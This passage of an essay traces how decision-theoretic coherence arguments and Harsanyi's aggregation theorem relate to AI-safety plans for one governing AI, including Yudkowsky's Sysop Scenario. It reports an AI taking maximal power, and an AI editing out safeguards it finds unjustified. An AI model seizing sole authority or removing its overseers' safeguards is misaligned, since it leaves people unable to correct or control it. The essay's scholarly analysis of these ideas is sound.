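# How the weighted-utility-sum argument shaped plans for a single governing AI

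## From consistent choices to one AI for everyone: the three claims

The weighted-utility-sum argument is about what a very capable AI should do if it acts for many people at once. It starts with an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) ought to choose. The idea is that an agent whose choices are consistent acts as if it were maximizing a single numerical score. The next step is a result that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955: if such an agent also respects every unanimous preference among the people it serves, its score must be a weighted sum of their scores. From 2001 on, some of the AI safety writers who used these ideas also described plans in which one AI acts for all of humanity. This overlap does not by itself show that the mathematics led to the plans.

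### Utility and expected utility

An agent's preferences are a ranking of outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When an agent doesn't know which outcome its action will bring, decision theorists compare actions by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

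The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone setting out on a long walk with a 60 percent chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

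If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank the same as before. But leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and an agent needs some way to measure those gaps.

The standard way to measure utility uses lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, her utilities can be written as 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, because the starting point and the unit are arbitrary. Two travellers can have identical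 preferences, even over lotteries, when one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Their choices alone do not reveal this difference, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to add up different people's utilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 exactly when this kind of measurement works. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
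- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The theorem concerns how an observer can describe the preferences, so the agent need not calculate utilities itself.

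### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The usual argument for meeting the conditions is that an agent that doesn't can be led into a loss. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay 50 dollars for a taxi on each leg. After three rides it is back in Berkeley, 150 dollars poorer, and ready to go round again. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the agent wanted each trade but together they are a pure loss by its own standards.

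The taxi story comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 conference talk, posted on his site as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he made the general point that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. This is a coherence argument, which holds that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses, so we should expect capable agents to have consistent ones.

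The fullest informal statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he wrote the essay for readers who wonder why anyone should care about the formalism. He opens with a money pump built from pizza toppings and then moves to a hospital administrator named Robert, who has 100 million dollars and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three lives, a liver transplant costs a million and saves one, and training nurses in hygiene costs 10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert saves as many lives as he can, then (setting aside purchases too large for his budget) an observer can find a price per life, say 500,000 dollars, such that he buys everything that costs less per life and refuses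 everything that costs more. If no such price exists, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. His choices imply a price even if he never thinks of one or finds the idea repugnant.

The argument takes more work for gambles, where the claim is that an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities and do nothing else. Yudkowsky uses a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90 percent chance of five million. Most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of five million to a 50 percent chance of one million. Each choice sounds sensible, but no utility function permits both. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of one and five million dollars. The first preference requires u(1) > 0.9 × u(5). The second requires 0.45 × u(5) > 0.5 × u(1), and doubling both sides gives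 0.9 × u(5) > u(1), which contradicts the first.

These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where heads pays nothing and tails lets the agent play. Suppose a switch determines which gamble follows tails. It is set to A, a certain million, and can be moved to B, a 90 percent chance of five million. Before the flip, the agent is comparing a 50 percent chance of one million with a 45 percent chance of five million, and it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent is now comparing A with B directly, and it pays another penny to move the switch back. It has spent two cents to return to A, and it would have done better to leave the switch alone whichever way the coin landed.

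In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these stories intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He says that the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He is persuaded because many different results point to the same structure, though later critics have denied that the theorems establish as much as he thinks. He adds that coherence places no limit on what an agent values and has no bearing on whether it should count a stranger's happiness equally with its own. He writes that equal concern is utilitarianism, a separate philosophy.

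### Singletons and sovereigns

This literature often uses two terms for powerful decision-makers that are easy to confuse. One is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Bostrom adds that a singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

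A sovereign, by contrast, is a type of AI that acts in the world on its own judgment, toward goals that may be long-range. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes it from an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, points out that an AI with an office job would qualify, so a sovereign need not rule anyone. A reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, also warns against confusing a sovereign with a singleton.

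The most important plans in this history combine the two ideas in a single-sovereign design, meaning one sovereign AI that acts for all of humanity with no authority above it.

### Three claims, three kinds of support

Getting from taxi rides to a single-sovereign design takes three claims:

1. A capable AI maximizes expected utility.
2. An AI that serves many people must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.
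3. One such AI should hold final authority.

Claim 1 needs decision theory and some reason to think that real machines will come to behave as the theory prescribes. Arbital argues that programmers don't want their AI to waste money on circular taxi rides, that training will tend to penalize such behavior, and that an AI able to modify itself may notice the waste and fix it. It concludes only that humans should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. The entry also lists ways claim 1 could fail. Some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm. A developer might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous hardware and forbidding it to change itself. There might also be a better theory of choice that nobody has found. Arbital therefore advises that a safe development method should not depend on claim 1 without a fallback. Expected utility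 remains the prevailing theory among philosophers, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to it.

Even if claim 1 is true, it doesn't follow that an AI will serve people, since an AI that wants only to fill the solar system with paperclips can be perfectly coherent. Claim 2 needs Harsanyi's theorem about groups and a moral premise, the unanimity condition, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the AI does too. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes claim 2 outright for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that reliably benefits people, and says that readers who dislike adding up utilities had "better learn to like it". Readers who accept adding up utilities still have to choose the weights,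 and the example of the two travellers with identical preferences shows that choice data don't determine them.

Claim 3 needs premises about security and politics, because a weighted sum is a way for a decision-maker to rank options, however many decision-makers there are. A public health agency could rank its programs by a weighted sum of citizens' utilities and still answer to a parliament. Ten governments could each build an AI that ranked options by such a sum. A world dictatorship would be a singleton even if the dictator gave no weight to anyone else's utility.

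Bostrom's own case for a singleton illustrates the relevant premises. He argued that a good one could prevent arms races, stop a scramble to colonize space from burning up shared resources, keep one group from using a technological lead against everyone else, and steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants. He also gave a practical argument against a singleton. When a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbors can intervene or outperform it, and more flourishing societies can inspire reform or revolution there. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He didn't mention utility functions in any of this reasoning, and a reader could accept all of it while rejecting claims 1 and 2.

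Vocabulary may be one source of confusion. According to a short entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity would count as a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. That makes coherence a sign of a singleton, but it gives no reason to think that a coherent agent must hold power alone, and the AI with the office job is a counterexample.

### The story in dates

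Yudkowsky described an AI with the greatest obtainable power years before Omohundro's talk or the LessWrong post on Harsanyi. This order of publication is some evidence against the view that the mathematics came first and the idea of a single AI followed. It is not decisive, because both theorems were already decades old when Yudkowsky wrote, and anyone could have had them in mind.

- **2001.** Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sees no good reason why a successful Friendly AI should hold back from superintelligence and the greatest material power it can get. He thinks that the tendency to abuse power is a product of human evolution, which an AI need not share.
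- **2004.** Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that the AI carry out what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought further. "Coherent" here means agreement among people's wishes, a different thing from consistency in one agent's choices.
- **2005.** Bostrom publishes his definition of a singleton, writing up remarks from 2002.
- **2008.** Omohundro applies the coherence argument to AI systems in general.
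- **By January 2013.** The LessWrong post turns Harsanyi's theorem into a rule for Friendly AI.
- **2014.** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sets the sovereign beside the oracle and the genie.
- **2017.** Yudkowsky writes *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.
- **2019.** Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, sets out a plan for building a utility function from one person's conflicting preferences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, publishes *Human Compatible*, in which machines serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.
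- **2023 to 2026.** The argument shifts to the foundations. Posts that link back to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* include "There are no coherence theorems" in February 2023, "What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?" in June 2024, and "On The Independence Axiom" in March 2026.

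## Harsanyi's theorem and its use as a rule for Friendly AI

Claim 2 rests on a proof that John Harsanyi wrote for economists and moral philosophers. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham thought the best outcome was the one with the largest total well-being, but they gave almost no reason for adding up people's well-being rather than combining it some other way. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived the sum from assumptions that don't mention adding.

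### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and another decision-maker who ranks outcomes on their behalf. Harsanyi took this decision-maker to be anyone making a moral judgment about society, while the Friendly AI version gives the role to the AI.

The first assumption is that each person's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that a utility function describes them. The second is that the AI's preferences meet the same conditions. The third is a form of the unanimity condition: whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI is indifferent too. It follows that the AI's utility function has the form

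U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

where u₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is a fixed number, and so on for everyone else. The constant makes no difference to any choice.

The third assumption makes the AI's ranking depend only on the people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi wanted to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". In this original form, some weights can be zero or negative. Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition in a footnote, under which the decision-maker prefers one lottery to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. This makes every weight positive.

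### Why the utilities have to add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs only two people and some fruit. The numbers here are added for illustration.

Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, so her utility for an apple is 0.6. By the same method, Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8. The AI's utility runs from 0, when both people get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The problem is to find the AI's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

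Suppose the AI gives a score of 0.5 to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, an outcome where only Ann gets anything good. Ann is indifferent between an apple and her 60 percent lottery, and Bob has a coconut either way, so the AI must be indifferent too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Similarly, if the AI gives 0.5 to a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

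The next step compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the AI must be too, and the expected scores must be equal. The second toss has an expected score of half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.35. The first has half of the unknown score for the apple and strawberry together, plus half of zero. The unknown score must therefore be 0.7, which is 0.3 + 0.4. The two 0.5s are the weights, and the same steps work for any other pair.

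The unanimity condition also rules out valuing equality for its own sake, as the coin tosses illustrate. In the first toss Ann and Bob win or lose together, while in the second exactly one of them gets a coconut. An AI that disliked inequality for its own sake would prefer the first toss, but the condition forbids this because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who think equality valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the condition for lotteries.

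*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) says Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to produce a variety of new proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to an assumption he left unstated until 1992, that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. The second coin toss needs this assumption because it pairs Ann's apple with Bob's coconut. Later proofs do without it, though more than one set of weights may then fit the same preferences. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who slightly violates the unanimity condition still comes close to maximizing a weighted sum.

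### An AI that favors the worse-off

A second example shows what goes wrong for an AI that refuses to add. It has three options, which give two people these utilities:

| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the AI favors whoever is worse off. It prefers C to both A and B, because C leaves nobody with less than 4. By independence, since it prefers C to A, it must prefer an even chance of C or B to the coin toss between A and B. Since it prefers C to B, it must also prefer C for certain to an even chance of C or B. It therefore prefers C to the coin toss. But the toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 from C, so the AI's attempt to be fair leads it to reject the option both people would choose.

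C never has the highest weighted sum. It scores 4 times the total of the two weights. The person with the larger weight has at least half of that total, so the option that gives this person 10 scores at least 5 times the total. If the weights are equal, A and B tie for first with 5 times the total.

The AI could still favor the worse-off by dropping one of the assumptions. It could drop the unanimity condition and insist on C. Or it could drop independence and rank every lottery by the lower of the two expected utilities, which puts the toss ahead of C, 5 to 4. It would then prefer the toss to either of its possible results, and would want to switch to C once the coin had landed.

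### Mennen's three axioms

Alex Mennen applied the theorem to AI in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which was online by 12 January 2013, when another LessWrong post linked to it. He wrote that a Friendly AI would have to aggregate each person's preferences into one utility function, and that any method other than a weighted sum can lead it to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. He used three axioms:

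1. Every person, and the AI, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. If every person prefers A to B, so does the AI.
3. There are at least two choices, A and B, such that every person prefers A to B.

The second and third axioms replace Harsanyi's condition about indifference, and Mennen proved that they imply it. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Take some C that everyone prefers to D, and mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B. Everyone now prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too, however small the chance. By continuity, the AI can't prefer B to A. The third axiom only guarantees that such a C and D exist. Mennen thought this would almost always be true, since even terrorists care a little about something other than frustrating everyone else.

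He expected readers to ask for a separate term for equality in the AI's utility function. He replied that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their own utility functions already reflect. A person's utility function gives a dollar more value when she is poor, which is also why she would turn down an even bet of half her savings. Adding a term for equality would count the same concern twice and could lead the AI to make a choice that humanity unanimously opposes.

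In the comments, a reader asked about an AI that ranks lotteries by the expected utility of whoever does worst. Mennen answered with three outcomes that give two people (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The AI is equally likely to face a choice between the first and second or between the second and third. It picks (1, 1) in either case, so each person can expect 1. An AI that added utilities would pick (0, 4) in one case and (4, 0) in the other, so each person could expect 2. If the two people had to pick an AI before knowing which choice would come up, both would pick the one that adds utilities. The reply is a good one, but it relies on judging the AI in advance, and the person who ends up with 0 may see it differently afterwards.

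Another commenter thought Mennen was overstating the result, because someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can always reject a premise. Mennen agreed, and edited the post to say that he was assuming a fixed population with fixed preferences. Without that assumption, people would have a reason to produce like-minded children, or to kill their opponents, before the AI added up everyone's utilities. A different commenter imagined one agent who wants a universe of paperclips and another who wants staples, and argued that a fair bargain between them might require a coin toss, but that no coherent AI could strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes.

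The theorem soon became a standard reference. In March 2013, the top-scoring comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) called it more relevant to CEV than Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem, which shows that no voting rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) described Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument in the alignment literature for aggregating preferences, citing Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) and Abram Demski (2018). This is good evidence of influence on claim 2.

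### Choosing the weights

The weights can be very unfair. A commenter on Mennen's post noticed that an AI could satisfy all three axioms by adopting one person's utility function and ignoring everybody else's. Mennen agreed, since this is a weighted sum with all but one of the weights set to zero. Harsanyi's stronger condition rules out zero weights, but it would still allow a weight of one for a dictator and one billionth for each of his subjects.

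Giving everyone equal weight does not solve the problem, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. In the table above, A and B tie under equal weights. Doubling all of the second person's utilities changes none of her preferences, but B becomes (0, 20) and equal weights now favor it. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful.

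Under the principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this principle would put everyone on the same scale if people's levels of well-being were already comparable, but the theorem doesn't supply those comparisons. Harsanyi thought that a decision-maker who meets the theorem's conditions must act as if it had made them, even when it lacks the facts to make them objectively.

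One way to compare people's utilities is to find a natural unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This assumes that a barely noticeable increase is worth the same to everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income.

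Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities by a common rule. Mennen suggested fitting them all within the same bounds, partly as an answer to the "utility monster", a hypothetical being that gets far more utility out of resources than anyone else. He conceded that there is no objective way to define an unbiased rule. With bounds of 0 and 1, for instance, the scaling depends on which outcomes are on the list. If someone adds an outcome that a person considers ten times as far below her best outcome as her previous worst, the differences in utility between her other outcomes shrink to a tenth of their former size.

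This problem also arises in applied work. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines stakeholders' preferences by averaging the weights they put on various criteria, after rescaling each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1. The method needs some common scale, but the paper notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally. The average then puts about 2.4 times as much weight on the first criterion as on the second under the squares rule, and 3 times as much under the other rule. With the same preferences, a policy that gains one point on the first criterion and loses 2.7 on the second would therefore fail under the squares rule but pass under the other.

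Adding people's utility functions can also put altruists at a disadvantage. In an example from Mennen's comments, an egoist cares only about his own happiness, and an altruist cares about the average of the egoist's happiness and her own. The sum gives the egoist's happiness three times the weight of the altruist's. A designer who thinks this unfair would have to correct for it, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do so.

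The theorem does require the weights to stay the same across issues. Another commenter imagined Alice, who values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob, who values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the cure for breast cancer. Suppose an AI counts Bob's opinion double on prostate cancer because it mostly affects men, and Alice's double on breast cancer because it mostly affects women. The cure for prostate cancer then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the cure for breast cancer 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI picks the cure for prostate cancer even though both people prefer the other.

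### Whether these utilities measure well-being

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives go, which is what utilitarians want to add up. John Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991. An observer can describe the same preferences with many different numerical scales, and the weighted sum appears only if the observer picks one on which people rank gambles by expected utility.

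Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of his or her well-being. One outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total well-being is the same in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so an AI that adds utilities with equal weights prefers the even split. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because gains to the worse-off count for more. With the same utility function, each person is also cautious, preferring 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's reading, the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. This is a more exact form of Mennen's answer about equality. It requires the AI's concern for equality to match people's caution about their own lives, and anyone who thinks that fairness between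 people is a separate matter from prudence will reject that constraint.

Harsanyi did not fully answer Sen's objection. He replied that Sen would have society act on a sum of utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was right to do so, because the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale before decision theory. In the same way, "twice the size" can mean twice the height of a box or twice its volume. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to choose a scale, and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". She still agrees with the critics that the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

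In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) gave a formal reply. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who adds up well-being when outcomes are certain, and suppose that this person's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that the well-being numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Any other decision-maker who meets the conditions must maximize a weighted version of the same sum. The result depends heavily on the supposition about lotteries, which a utilitarian who measures well-being in some other way would have to deny.

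Scholars still disagree about what Harsanyi's theorem implies. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he did not accept the repair to Harsanyi's argument that John Broome and Mathias Risse had based on it. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes a measure of welfare that separates how well off people are from how they feel about risks to their welfare. With that measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also argues that Harsanyi tacitly assumed that society is neutral toward such risks even when its members are not.

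The objection leaves the formal constraint on an AI designer unchanged, because an AI that meets the axioms still maximizes a weighted sum of the numbers that describe people's choices between gambles, whatever those numbers measure. Mennen himself warned that twice as much utility does not mean twice as much goodness. But the objection does weaken the case for the unanimity condition. Someone who thinks that what is good for people can differ from their preferences over gambles has less reason to want an AI that always defers to those preferences. The condition is also harder to defend when people disagree about the odds. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem assumes they all use the same probabilities.

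### Who does the maximizing

A weighted sum doesn't need one all-powerful decision-maker, as the examples of the public health agency and the ten governments showed. The mistake in the cancer example came from weights that changed with the subject. Avoiding it doesn't require a single decision-maker either, because any number of agencies could use the same weights.

A single objective is also different from a single AI. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how developers who train language models on human feedback compress many people's judgments into one reward signal. Several companies do this, each for its own models.

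The word "maximize" can also mislead. Some of Mennen's commenters asked about a parliament in which delegates for different people or moral theories bargain over each decision. If nobody could improve on the parliament's result without making someone else worse off, then some weighted sum would have picked the same result, except in cases that need a coin toss. One commenter denied that this makes the parliament a maximizer of that sum. By the same logic, he wrote, every computation that outputs a whole number above 1 would be multiplying primes.

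Mennen assumes, without argument, that a single AI will choose for everyone. The post refers throughout to "the FAI" and discusses only what utility function it should have.

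## The Singularity Institute's early case for one AI, 2001 to 2012

The Singularity Institute had been writing about a single, very powerful AI for more than ten years by the time Mennen asked what utility function "the FAI" should have. *Creating Friendly AI*, its main early text, which Yudkowsky finished in June 2001, contains an informal version of claim 1 and an argument for claim 3, about 180 pages apart.

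### A mind built around top-level goals

Yudkowsky begins with a thermostat, which steers a room toward 73 degrees by turning on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74. A mind also steers the world, but it first predicts where each action would lead. Some of its goals are supergoals, which it wants for their own sake. The rest are subgoals, which it wants only because it expects them to lead to something else. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get in, and gets in to drive to work.

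In his example, a mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so doing A is worth 14.81 more. If some event E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the rating of A later drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E falls to about 8.35. E has no value of its own, so if the mind learns that E doesn't lead to A, it stops valuing E.

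Subgoals save a mind effort, but with enough computing power it could do without them and predict the "expected supergoal fulfillment" of every possible action. Yudkowsky writes that a well-designed goal system should think of itself as approximating this ideal. The ideal is very close to maximizing expected utility, though he offers no axioms or theorem to support it there.

Yudkowsky offers an early coherence argument. He imagines an AI that always takes the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could rewrite its own code, this incoherence would "rapidly tear the mind apart from the inside", unless the AI froze in a string of error messages. The AI damages itself through its own edits, whereas a money pump requires someone to offer it bad trades. The argument works against an AI that chooses almost at random. It is much weaker against a mild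 inconsistency, such as the Allais preferences, because an AI with those preferences might rewrite itself for years without trouble. Yudkowsky adds that the alphabetical AI would be entirely acceptable if it somehow behaved well and continued to do so as it modified itself. He cared about coherence because he thought good behavior required it.

The same concern with self-modification shapes Yudkowsky's advice on safety. If a programmer replaces an AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI will switch back as soon as it notices. He expects an AI to remove in the same way any rule that programmers add without a justification in the AI's own goals. The AI therefore has to agree with its safeguards, a condition he calls "unity of will." He thinks this is possible because an AI need not favor itself. It could judge its own reliability as it would judge that of any other new, untested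 machine. It might then accept a goal of halting self-improvement after 50,000 changes that no human has checked, a second goal of shutting down at 51,000, and an automatic shutdown at 51,050 in case the goals fail.

"Unity of will" concerns the programmers and their AI, not humanity as a whole, and it provides no way to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky called the AI he hoped for a Transition Guide, meaning a Friendly AI intelligent enough to influence the world in ways no group of humans could. He thought it would probably set up a Sysop Scenario (a sysop is the operator of a computer system), in which one AI serves as the operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space.

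In Yudkowsky's sketch of how this might look, everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and uploading (moving their mind onto a computer), with a six-billionth share of the Solar System as property. Owners could do whatever they liked with their matter, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky warned that the picture was childishly human, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

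The alternative Yudkowsky had in mind came from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of uploaded people live in independent communities called polises. He thought Egan had not explained what keeps the peace among them, and he gave two reasons to doubt that anything would.

He called the first "flipping through the deck", because anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. Suppose that every AI that reaches superintelligence founds a polis with its own definition of Friendliness. Most are good, and some are bad but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone who isn't already behind the defenses of another superintelligence. If, for illustration, each new superintelligence had an independent 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63 percent among the first hundred and 99 percent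 among the first five hundred.

The second problem arises if defense is stronger than attack. A ruling class could then create trillions of conscious victims inside its own polis and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis". A Sysop running underneath every polis would prevent both outcomes, because it would not carry out the attack or the torture.

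Both arguments are about security. They don't mention consistent preferences, and they would work equally well whether the Sysop ranked outcomes by a weighted sum or only followed a list of forbidden acts. They also support any authority that could enforce the same rules everywhere, not just a single AI. The Sysop could itself turn out to be an aggressor. If it had the same 1 percent chance of being one, the total risk would be far lower than with five hundred superintelligences, but nobody would be left to resist if it went wrong.

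The concern with security predates the Institute's founding in July 2000. *The Plan to Singularity*, written before then, defines the goal as "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", which allows for more than one.

### A decision for the AI

Yudkowsky classed the Sysop Scenario as a subgoal, worth pursuing only for its predicted results, and did not want programmers to write it into an AI. If someone proved that the deck and hell-polis problems were imaginary, or that a Sysop wouldn't solve them, he would no longer have a reason to favor one. He listed several objections, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that relying on only one is unsafe. He treated these as factual statements that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to choose many independent civilizations.

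Yudkowsky's theory of goals makes a single AI optional, because an AI that judges everything by its expected results has no reason to insist on being the only one. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes a world with many Friendly AIs and no Sysop, in which the AIs take part in politics as unbiased voices and refuse to develop nanotechnological weapons.

But leaving the choice to the AI probably does not answer one of the objections on Yudkowsky's list, that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule on everyone. A person who believes this is unlikely to think that a prediction could refute it, and whichever future the AI picks, it picks for everyone. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought that humanity's destiny would very probably fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI, even if the AI then decided not to use its power.

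In an August 2001 mailing-list exchange, the researcher Anders Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. He argued that such rulers fail because they need accurate information about everybody's preferences, and that an AI with this information would have to process about as much of it as the rest of society put together. As society grew more complex, the AI would have to grow too, until society either stopped growing or spent most of its resources monitoring itself. Sandberg preferred a messier world in which disasters happen and countermeasures evolve.

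Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute defended the Sysop in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001). He wrote that it would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being it watched, and that it could store what it learned about each new thing it met. He compared it to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it.

Sandberg's despot would need something like a weighted sum of utilities because it has to know what people want. The Institute was defending Atkins's constitution, which mainly has to specify what people must not do to each other and doesn't need such a sum. Atkins also mentioned that the Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now preferred the term "Transition Guide". This was a change of vocabulary, since he went on defending the scenario.

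### Omohundro's drives

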